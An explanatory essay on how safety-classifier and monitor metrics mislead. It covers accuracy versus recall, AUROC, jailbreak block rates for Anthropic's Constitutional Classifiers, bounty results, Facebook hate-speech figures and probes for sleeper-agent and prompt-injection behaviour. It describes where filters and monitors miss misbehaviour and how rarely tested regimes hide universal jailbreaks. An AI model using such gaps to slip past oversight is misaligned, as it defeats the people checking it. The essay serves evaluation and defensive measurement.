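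Human reviewers also make mistakes. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to users in distress for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If reviewers in the running example wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 1,000 as dangerous, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 250 of these mistakes and only 25 dangerous conversations. The company would need a second reviewer to check every conversation the first labelled dangerous.

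Statisticians can combine a small labelled sample with the classifier's output on a much larger set. One such method, PPI++, starts from the rate people found in the sample and adjusts it according to how the classifier's flag rate differs between the sample and the larger set. In Fiedler's simulations, it was more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the classifier was poor. But Fiedler was estimating how often models answer correctly, which is far from rare. For a harm that affects 1 conversation in 10,000, a small labelled sample would probably contain no harmful conversations.

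The company could save most of the work by having people check only the flags, which would take about 425 hours. Dividing the 95 dangerous conversations they confirm by the recall of 95% gives an estimated total of 100. This estimate doesn't depend on the false positive rate, and a mistake about recall has a limited effect. If recall were really 80%, the total would be about 119. But the filter may miss some kind of dangerous conversation that was never in the engineers' test, and reviewers could discover that only by reading unflagged conversations, nearly all of which are harmless.

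## How does the choice of metric change the message?

In the running example, the filter classifies 99.5% of a million conversations correctly. It gets about 5,005 wrong, missing 5 dangerous ones and flagging about 5,000 harmless ones. A program that never flagged anything would get only the 100 dangerous conversations wrong, so its accuracy would be 99.99%. If the company judged the filter on accuracy alone, it should switch the filter off.

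| | The filter | Never flags | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Recall | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | 1.9% | no flags to count | 0.01% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.25% | 50% | 50% |

In each of the first three rows, a useless program has the best figure.

Real traffic can be just as lopsided. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts included self-harm, so a program that never flagged self-harm would have been 99.96% accurate. When the team checked its human labellers, they agreed with auditors on nearly everything because nearly everything was harmless, so the agreement rate was of little use for finding mistakes. The team switched to auditing small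 samples of likely harmful items in each category.

Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the classifier correctly passes. Both useless programs score poorly on it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which compares AI monitors that check written reasoning for errors, uses it as the main measure. But it gives the two rates equal weight no matter how rare the harm is. A filter with 99.5% recall and a 5% false positive rate would score 97.25%, the same as the company's filter. In the running example, it would catch four or five more dangerous conversations and wrongly flag 45,000 more harmless ones.

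Another common summary, the F1 score, combines precision and recall and ignores the harmless items that a classifier correctly passes. The filter's F1 score is 97% on the engineers' balanced test but under 4% in real use, because its precision is much lower there. F1 can also be misleadingly high for classifiers that flag too much. *REALIS* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-generated images, ranks one detector second on a version of F1 even though that detector flagged 59% of real photographs.

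### Facebook's 97% and its 3–5%

Meta used to publish a "proactive detection rate" for hate speech on Facebook, which is easy to mistake for recall. Kantor's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* defines it as the share of removed hate speech that the company found before any user reported it. The rate was 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017 and about 95% by late 2020. In October 2021, Rosen's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* put it at over 97%.

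Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, was replying to a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked internal documents. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* republished the report's opening. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. In March 2021, another team estimated 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

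The 97% and the 3–5% can both be true because they have different denominators. Suppose users publish 100 hateful posts and Facebook removes four, all of which its software found first. The proactive rate is 4 out of 4, or 100%, because it excludes the 96 posts that stayed up. The share of hateful posts removed is 4 out of 100, or 4%.

The proactive rate can even rise because moderation gets worse. Suppose Facebook had removed eight of the 100 posts, four found by software and four reported by users, for a proactive rate of 50%. If the company then stopped acting on users' reports, the rate would double to 100% while the number of removals halved. Something like this seems to have happened. According to the Journal, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints in about 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which "inflated the apparent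 success of the technology in its public statistics". It's unclear from the published excerpt how much of the rise came from these changes, and better software probably contributed too.

It is also unclear what the leaked estimates are fractions of. The Journal describes them as shares of views, so one viral post could outweigh thousands that hardly anyone saw. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who copied the documents, also filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An internal document cited in those complaints, and quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, gives the figure as "less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted to Facebook", which is a share of posts. The March 2021 study, as quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, refers only to "3-5% of hate". The estimates do agree that automated removal dealt with a small fraction of the hate speech.

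Some journalists read the proactive rate as recall. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that "more than 97% of content deemed hateful or dangerous is removed by AI" and attributed the claim to the company. Rosen had written that, of the content the company removed, it found 97% before users reported it, and in the same post that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

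### Is prevalence a better measure?

Rosen argued that people should judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of content views that include hate speech. By mid-2021, prevalence was about 0.05%, or 5 views in 10,000, down from 0.10–0.11% in the third quarter of 2020. He also objected that the leaked figures ignored much of what the company did. When Facebook's software flagged a post as possible hate speech but without enough confidence to delete it, the company could show the post to fewer people. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman quoted in ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021), said the 3–5% figure left this out.

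Prevalence is a much better measure than the proactive rate. Facebook estimates it by having people label a sample of what users see, so it includes hate speech that both the software and the users missed. If Facebook neglected users' complaints, prevalence would tend to rise. Prevalence also describes something users care about, which is how often they see hate speech. At 5 views in 10,000, someone who sees 200 posts a day would come across it about once every ten days.

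But prevalence doesn't measure how well the classifiers work. It would halve if people viewed the same amount of hate speech but twice as much content overall. Rosen credited AI with "a significant portion" of the fall. He may be right, but the prevalence figures alone can't separate the effect of AI from changes in what people post and read. Facebook could also lower prevalence by removing posts more aggressively, which would delete far more harmless ones, so decision-makers also need to see the false alarm rate. Rosen acknowledged this risk when he explained why the company sets a high threshold for automatic removal.

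A worldwide average can also hide places where moderation barely works. According to internal records in Haugen's filings, Facebook lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, so much anti-Muslim content "is never flagged or actioned". Kantor says the prevalence samples cover different languages and regions, but the headline figure combines them.

Prevalence therefore measures how much hate speech people see, which was Rosen's question. The Journal's question was whether AI finds and removes most harmful content, as executives had told the public for years that it would. Neither the 97% nor the 0.05% settles that, because neither is the share of hate speech the software acts on. Platforms now also report error rates under European Union law, and the denominators of those rates need the same care.

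### Two classifiers with the same AUROC

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds with AUROC. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes this metric, for a detector of mistakes by AI agents, as the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. With an AUROC of 0.95, a dangerous conversation scores higher than a safe one in 95 of 100 such pairs. That does not mean the classifier catches 95% of dangerous conversations at a practical threshold.

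Classifier A gives 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations higher scores than any harmless one, but can't tell the other ten from harmless ones. Each of the 90 scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation every time, and each of the other ten does so half the time on average, so the AUROC is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. On a graph of recall against the false positive rate, A's curve rises vertically to 90% recall and then runs straight to the top right corner.

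B gives every dangerous conversation a fairly high score, but a tenth of the harmless ones score just as high. Each dangerous conversation outscores 90% of the harmless ones and wins half its comparisons with the rest, so the AUROC is again 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. B's curve rises in a straight line and reaches 100% recall at a false positive rate of 10%.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million | A catches | B catches |
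|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 1 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 10% | about 100,000 | 91 | 100 |

A company that can review 1,000 false alarms should choose A, which catches 90 times as many dangerous conversations as B at that limit. B is better only at false positive rates above about 9%, which might suit a first stage that uses little compute and passes its flags to another classifier. AUROC gives no reason to prefer either, because most of the area under the curve comes from false positive rates that no company would accept for a harm this rare.

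Actual monitors show similar gaps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a model's internal activations. One that looked for high-stakes requests reached an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate below 5%, it caught 64% of those requests. Part of the shortfall came from a cautious threshold. Gao had only 69 harmless examples from which to set it, and it turned out stricter than necessary, with an actual false positive rate of 0.7%.

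A second monitor was meant to predict when an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in material it read. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance, and so classed the evidence as insufficient. The AUROC was also calculated on individual runs, whereas each case combined up to ten attempts. Still, a monitor able to catch a tenth of such cases would miss all 38 only about 2% of the time.

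Choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean choosing the worse one. Gao retrained another monitor to concentrate on low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the setting meant to give a 10% false positive rate, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result is an example of AUROC falling while performance at a chosen setting improves. It is not a good reason to adopt the training method, because it was exploratory and a similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

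A classifier can rank content well but have a poorly chosen threshold. One image detector in *REALIS* had an AUROC of 0.81 on the hardest images but caught only 12% of the AI-generated ones at its default threshold, because it scored almost every image, real or generated, below 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more, but a buyer who relied on the AUROC and kept the default would miss 88% of the generated images.

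### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Alignment researchers are advised to report recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, a practice borrowed from work on privacy attacks. Anthropic built detectors for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when they saw a particular cue, and reported AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99. But in the headline result, recall fell from 97% at a false positive rate of 5% to 89% at 1% and 26% at 0.1%. A company that screened a million conversations and had time for only 1,000 false alarms would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, at which this detector would catch 26% of the misbehavior.

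Recent papers report different metrics. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives both AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate, and notes that recall can matter more when monitoring is costly. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses AUROC because it does not change with the base rate, which helps when comparing models that make errors at different rates. Recall at a fixed false positive rate shares this advantage over accuracy and precision. Tests of jailbreak filters often report attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed.

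*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) follows the advice closely. It reports how much misaligned behaviour a safety classifier catches at three low false positive rates. It gives these results for the classifier alone and combined with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, two measures of how unusual a text is.

| Monitor | Recall at 0.5% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% |
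|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

A different combination does best in each column. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the three are within about one point of each other, and the six-point lead at 2% disappears at 1%. A developer who picked the rate after seeing the results could truthfully present any of the three as the best. The company that will use the monitor should therefore choose the rate beforehand, based on how many false alarms its staff can handle.

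Low rates also take many examples to measure. Gao's formula requires at least 59 independent harmless examples to set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to keep it below 0.1%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 such examples, too few to justify any threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm always has a false positive rate of 0%, and Gao declined to report that result as a success.

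### Confidence scores and the Raine complaint

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The family's *First Amended Complaint* cites two kinds of percentage. It alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages as self-harm content, giving 181 of them a confidence score above 50% and 23 a score above 90%. It also states that, according to "OpenAI's own documentation", the company's Moderation API, which scores text and images for harmful content, "can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy".

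A confidence score describes one message, while accuracy describes a classifier's performance over many messages. In its developer guide, OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the input contains content in a given category, and advises treating it as a signal rather than an automatic decision to block. In the self-harm category, the score is about the message's content, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the writer will come to harm. A message describing a past crisis could score high, and a guarded message from someone in danger could score low.

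OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says the scores of the model released that September more accurately represent the probability of a violation. If scores are well calibrated in this way, about 90 of every 100 messages that score 0.9 are violations. But good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 conversations is dangerous, so a program that gave every conversation a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated but find none of the dangerous ones.

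The complaint blurs this distinction by saying that the final image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, "scored 0% for self-harm risk". The score is the model's confidence about what an image contains, and the API gives no estimate of the risk to the person who sent it. If the allegation is correct, the image was a grave miss, and we would need the classifier's recall, rather than its accuracy, to know how often such misses happen.

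The source of the 99.8% is unclear. The complaint doesn't identify the document, and the figure is not in the text of OpenAI's 2024 announcement or its current guide, although the guide may have read differently in 2025. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) doesn't contain it either. It rates the same model by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and gives 0.841 for self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These scores are not accuracies, so an AUPRC of 0.841 doesn't mean the model is right 84% of the time. AUPRC also depends on how common harmful items are in the test set.

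Even if OpenAI did publish the 99.8% figure, readers could learn little from it about how much self-harm content the system catches. If it meant the share of all messages classified correctly, a program that never flagged self-harm would have scored higher, at 99.96%, on the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled. The figure is also a best case, because it is given as "up to" 99.8%. The family uses it to argue that OpenAI could recognise the danger their son was in, but the 377 alleged flags are much more direct evidence of what the system detected.

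Another pair of figures in the complaint has a clearer source, the *GPT-5 System Card*. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-question tests and 73.5% in longer conversations. The complaint calls these success rates for "identifying" such content, but it also says the tests examined the chatbot's answers. The scores therefore measure how safely GPT-4o responded, not how well the moderation classifier detected self-harm.

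## What does "95% of jailbreaks blocked" mean?

In February 2025, Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers, a filter against jailbreaks used to get help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. The same day, VentureBeat reported in its headline that the method blocks 95% of jailbreaks. Anthropic still used the figure when it described the filter's successor in January 2026.

The filter consists of two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained both on examples that AI models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). According to Anthropic's blog post of the same title (2025), the filter reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of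 5,000 real conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

### Two ways to get 95%

| Out of 10,000 test prompts | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 8,600 | 440 |
| Failed | 1,400 | 9,560 |

With the filter in place, 95.6% of the prompts failed. But 1,400 of them failed without it, because Claude is trained to refuse some requests. The filter cut the number that succeeded from 8,600 to 440, a reduction of 94.9%. Anthropic has described the result both ways. In 2025 it wrote that over 95% of attempts were refused, and in 2026 it wrote that the filter had blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's training. The two figures differ by less than one percentage point, so confusing them does little harm here.

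A block rate can include attempts that would have failed without the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues sampled prompts that human testers had sent to an early version of the filter. About 14% of these succeeded against Claude alone, and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers running. A company could truthfully announce that its system blocked 99.5% of these attempts, although about 86% would have failed anyway. The classifiers cut the number of successful attempts by about 96%.

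Claude with no filter therefore "blocked" 14% of the synthetic prompts and about 86% of the human ones. This is probably mainly because the researchers had removed synthetic prompts that didn't work even on a model without safety training, whereas the human sample was full of failed attempts. The tests also defined a successful jailbreak differently. In the synthetic test, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, and in the human test it had to earn at least half the unrestricted model's score.

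TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* subtracted 4.4 from 86 and reported "an 81.6% reduction in successful jailbreaks". The success rate fell by 81.6 percentage points, which is a 94.9% reduction, so TechRadar understated the filter's effect by confusing the two.

The test also graded complete answers, although users see an answer while Claude is still writing it. In a separate check on 10,000 outputs, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases it cut off the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

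### What harmless users pay

A rise of 0.38 percentage points means 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Over a million conversations, it would mean 3,800, fewer than the 5,000 false alarms in the running example.

Anthropic described the rise as "not statistically significant", meaning that a sample of 5,000 was too small to rule out chance. The true effect is still very unlikely to be zero, because a filter placed on top of Claude can add refusals but can't remove any. The true rise could also be larger than the measured 0.38 percentage points. If the result isn't significant, the margin of error around 0.38 includes zero. Under the approximation Anthropic used, the margin is the same size on both sides, so it also includes 0.76, or 7,600 extra refusals per million conversations.

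These refusals fall mostly on people who ask about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry-related questions from real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to those Claude refused by itself, about nine times the average increase in refusals. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions from a standard science test.

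### From a share of prompts to a determined person

The 95.6% figure comes from prompts that researchers built around ten questions about chemical weapons. A person who badly wants an answer will keep trying after one prompt fails.

Suppose ten people each had ten of the 100 dangerous conversations in the running example. The filter misses five conversations, so its recall is 95% no matter whose they are. If the misses fall at random, about four of the ten people get something through. If one skilled person accounts for all five misses, only that person does.

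If every attempt had a 4.4% chance of success, regardless of what had happened before, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.956ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 16 | 51% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 99% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the table can overstate or understate the chance of success. Many people have only a few ideas, and an idea that fails once will probably fail again when reworded, so 16 attempts may be equivalent to only two or three independent ones. In the extreme case, 4.4% of people know a method that works and nobody else does, so 16 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Anthropic could also investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Other people learn from each refusal. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it for other questions and share it, and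 their success rate from then on has little to do with 4.4%.

A rough check against Anthropic's public demonstration shows why 4.4% should not be used as a person's chance of success per try. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. If each attempt had a 4.4% chance of success, getting all eight answers would take about 180 attempts on average. The 339 participants Anthropic counted averaged nearly 900 chats each, so almost all of them should have finished, but only four did. The participants' prompts differed from the researchers', and most were probably weaker.

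Sharma and colleagues also multiply probabilities to argue that partial protection is more useful than it looks. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker needs good answers for all of them. In their model of a process with 50 steps, the filter cuts the chance of finishing by a factor of about 100,000. The model, which they call illustrative, assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. They acknowledge that real people could recover from some mistakes by asking again. A jailbreak that worked on every question would also undo most of the benefit, because the attacker would have good answers at all 50 steps.

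### Universal jailbreaks

Anthropic built the filter mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. You can't tell from an average over test prompts whether one exists. A filter could block 99.9% of prompts and still be vulnerable to one if the remaining 0.1% all used the same method.

To look for universal jailbreaks, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method, for a reward of up to $15,000. Of those invited, 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and sent in 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, although nine got answers to more than six. One report seemed to succeed, but the team traced it to a bug that let part of an answer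 through after the classifier had flagged it. The team did not count this as a classifier failure, although a real attacker would still have had the answer.

The bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 4.4% and the 0.38 points belong to a later version:

| Version | Weapons covered | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | about 44% | no universal jailbreak found in 3,000 hours |
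| Improved, broad | the same four | about 1.74% | fewer successes than the prototype on a sample of the bounty's prompts |
| Improved, narrow | chemical only | 0.38 points more than without the filter | 4.4% of synthetic prompts succeeded |

No version in the table combines the long unbroken test, the 95% block rate and the low refusal rate. A company that wants protection against all four kinds of weapon should look at the 1.74% refusal rate, or 17,400 refusals per million conversations, rather than the 0.38 points.

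The public demonstration, which like the narrow version covered only chemical weapons, did produce a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal, one borderline and the other two not universal. The success rate depends on who counts as a participant. Anthropic left out everyone who failed the first question because it wanted to count only people with some experience of jailbreaking. That left 339 participants, for a success rate of 1.2%. Among all 13,960 people who tried, the rate was 0.03%.

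In 2026, Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. In 2025, it had reported one from the demonstration and none from the bounty. Anthropic may have conflated the two events because the demonstration also offered cash prizes.

### In the headlines

Reporters had access to most of the caveats, and several printed them well below the headline. VentureBeat ended its article with Anthropic's warning that the filter may not prevent every universal jailbreak. It described the prototype and then gave the 4.4% as if it came from the same system. It also wrote, incorrectly, that the researchers had trained the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts, which would have made the test almost worthless. Sharma and colleagues had set aside 5,681 prompts built with methods that the training examples did not use, and they report the 95% for such prompts.

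TechRadar wrote in its headline that Anthropic says the system "can stop almost all AI jailbreaks". Its article cites the 0.38% rise in refusals as evidence of minimal impact and later mentions "impractically high refusal rates" without explaining that those were the prototype's.

Within a week, The Decoder (2025) reported that someone had managed to "bypass all the security mechanisms" protecting the model. The same update cited Jan Leike of Anthropic as saying that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which was true at that point. The bypass did not show that the 95% figure was false, though a reader who saw only the two sets of headlines might conclude that it did. A filter that stops 95% of test prompts lets the other 5% through, so it is not surprising that some of nearly 14,000 people found a way past it.

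The lead researcher, Mrinank Sharma, was more careful than the headlines. "We're not saying the system is bulletproof," he told MIT Technology Review (*Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 2025). He thought it was more useful to ask how much effort a jailbreak would take, since enough effort deters many people. That is closer to what an executive needs to know, and the percentage of prompts blocked doesn't measure it.

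### When testers find nothing

"No universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" is evidence of safety but not proof, and a simple calculation called the rule of three shows how strong that evidence is.

If each test has a probability p of exposing a failure, the chance that n independent tests expose none is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3 ÷ n. So if a filter catches all of 100 dangerous conversations, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it catches all of 1,000, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Gao's requirement of about 3,000 harmless examples to confirm a false positive rate below 0.1% follows from the same arithmetic.

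The rule also works for time. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of testing is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, another 3,000 hours would turn up three on average.

Deciding what counts as one test is harder. A person's successive attempts are usually similar, so counting each one makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Counting people is better because they work more or less separately. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, but up to about 1.6% of similar people, or one in 61, might succeed given the same time and rewards.

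The rule assumes that future attackers will be similar to the testers. Anthropic's testers had some advantages that attackers lack. They knew how the system was built, and they received feedback on which answers were good enough, whereas someone making a weapon might find out only by trying the instructions. But the $15,000 reward was small compared with what a state or a well-funded group could spend, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

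### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retested the old design alongside three newer ones. It counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning jailbreak methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
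|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| First intermediate version | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Second intermediate version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computing costs, which the final version raises by only about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original. The evidence on refusals is also fairly good, because it comes from a month of real traffic rather than 5,000 conversations. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter would refuse about 500 queries per million.

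Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the previous generation, which is a fairer baseline and makes the drop 32%. The 0.38% is a rise estimated from 19 conversations with a filter for chemical weapons, while the 0.073% is a share of queries with a filter for all four kinds of weapon, set to a threshold the team had chosen to keep refusals low.

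The final version had the lowest rate of the four, with one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but a single event is weak evidence for ranking it first. If it were as easy to break as the previous generation, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the second intermediate version, they would have found one or none about half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and some of the questions between rounds.

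Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours. This is therefore weaker evidence than the 3,000 hours of testing in 2025, although the system is probably better.

The earlier systems give some idea of how long a clean record lasts. In the new round of testing, participants found four methods that got the previous generation to answer every question in at least half the detail, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours. The second intermediate version did better in the bounty, where no method got it to answer every question in full detail. Expert testers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the bounty's participants had not been a good guide to what experts could do.

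A successful jailbreak can be less useful to an attacker than it seems, because the method that evades the filter may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude a graduate-level science test while using two methods that evade the older filter. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other, which suggests that some methods reduce accuracy much less than others.

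### ChatGPT agent's two filters

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives recall figures for the biological weapons filter on ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. A fast classifier first picks out content about biology, with a recall of 96%. A slower reasoning model then checks whether that content is dangerous, with a recall of 84%.

The system blocks something only if both stages flag it, so overall recall can't be higher than that of the weaker stage. Multiplying the two figures gives about 80%, which would mean that one dangerous item in five gets past the filter, while a reader who saw only the 96% would expect one in 25. If both figures held for the same set of dangerous items, overall recall would be between 80% and 84%, however much the two stages' misses overlapped.

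Even the 80% is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the two stages on different material. It tested the first on content resembling real traffic and the second on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher. The first figure measures how well the classifier recognises biology in general, but someone hiding a dangerous request might disguise the subject too. However, the filter has several chances to catch the same conversation, because it checks user messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers.

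The model's own refusals are a separate layer that reduces the number of dangerous answers reaching the user, because each one has to get past both the model and the filter. On hard prompts from testers with doctorates in relevant fields, the model responded safely 88% of the time. If the filter missed 20% of the remaining 12%, about 2.4% of the prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. This again assumes that the layers fail independently, but a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may well get past a filter that is itself an AI model.

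None of these percentages would have revealed the seven universal attacks that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found over four rounds of testing. The attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. The institute had information that real attackers would lack, such as the monitor's reasoning.

### Figures for newer models

OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that wasn't refused counts as a successful jailbreak, the success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a 79% reduction. OpenAI credits new training methods, so the 91.5% seems to describe the model's own refusals rather than the separate classifiers around it. This figure and Anthropic's 95% don't show which company's protection is better, because the subject,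 the prompts and the layer of defence all differ.

An outside test by SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats, gives the older model yet another score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The report also found that the model answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. The refusal rate would mean little without that result, because a model could refuse every high-risk prompt by refusing all prompts.

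Anthropic wrote of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Readers can't apply the rule of three to that statement alone, because it doesn't give the number of tests. Its meaning also depends on what counts as critical. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and has proposed one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a dispute that this lack of agreement caused in June 2026, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

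The highest percentage covers the narrowest set of attempts. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls, "in over 99% of cases". That figure excludes attempts that use any other technique.

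## Which error costs more, and who should set the threshold?

In the running example, the filter wrongly flags about 53 harmless conversations for each dangerous one it catches. If the company refuses every flagged conversation, the filter is better than no filter only if a miss is more than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would say a miss is that much worse for a filter against nerve agents but not for one against swearing, even if the two filters had identical error rates.

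### The expected-cost rule

Call the cost of a miss C_miss and the cost of a false alarm C_fa, in any unit, and let p be the probability that a particular conversation is dangerous. If the company flags the conversation, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. If it lets the conversation through, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

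p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa

which rearranges to

p > C_fa ÷ (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should flag anything more than 50% likely to be dangerous. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, and the company should flag even a conversation that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. A default threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if the company thinks the two errors are equally bad and the classifier's scores are true probabilities.

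The same reasoning applies to choosing between thresholds. The table compares the three thresholds from the first section with two options that need no classifier, using a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous. The last column gives the range of costs for which each option is the cheapest of the five.

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
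| No filter | 100 | 0 | fewer than 12 false alarms |
| Higher threshold | 15 | about 1,000 | 12 to 400 |
| As tested | 5 | about 5,000 | 400 to 11,700 |
| Lower threshold | 2 | about 40,000 | 11,700 to 480,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 999,900 | more than 480,000 |

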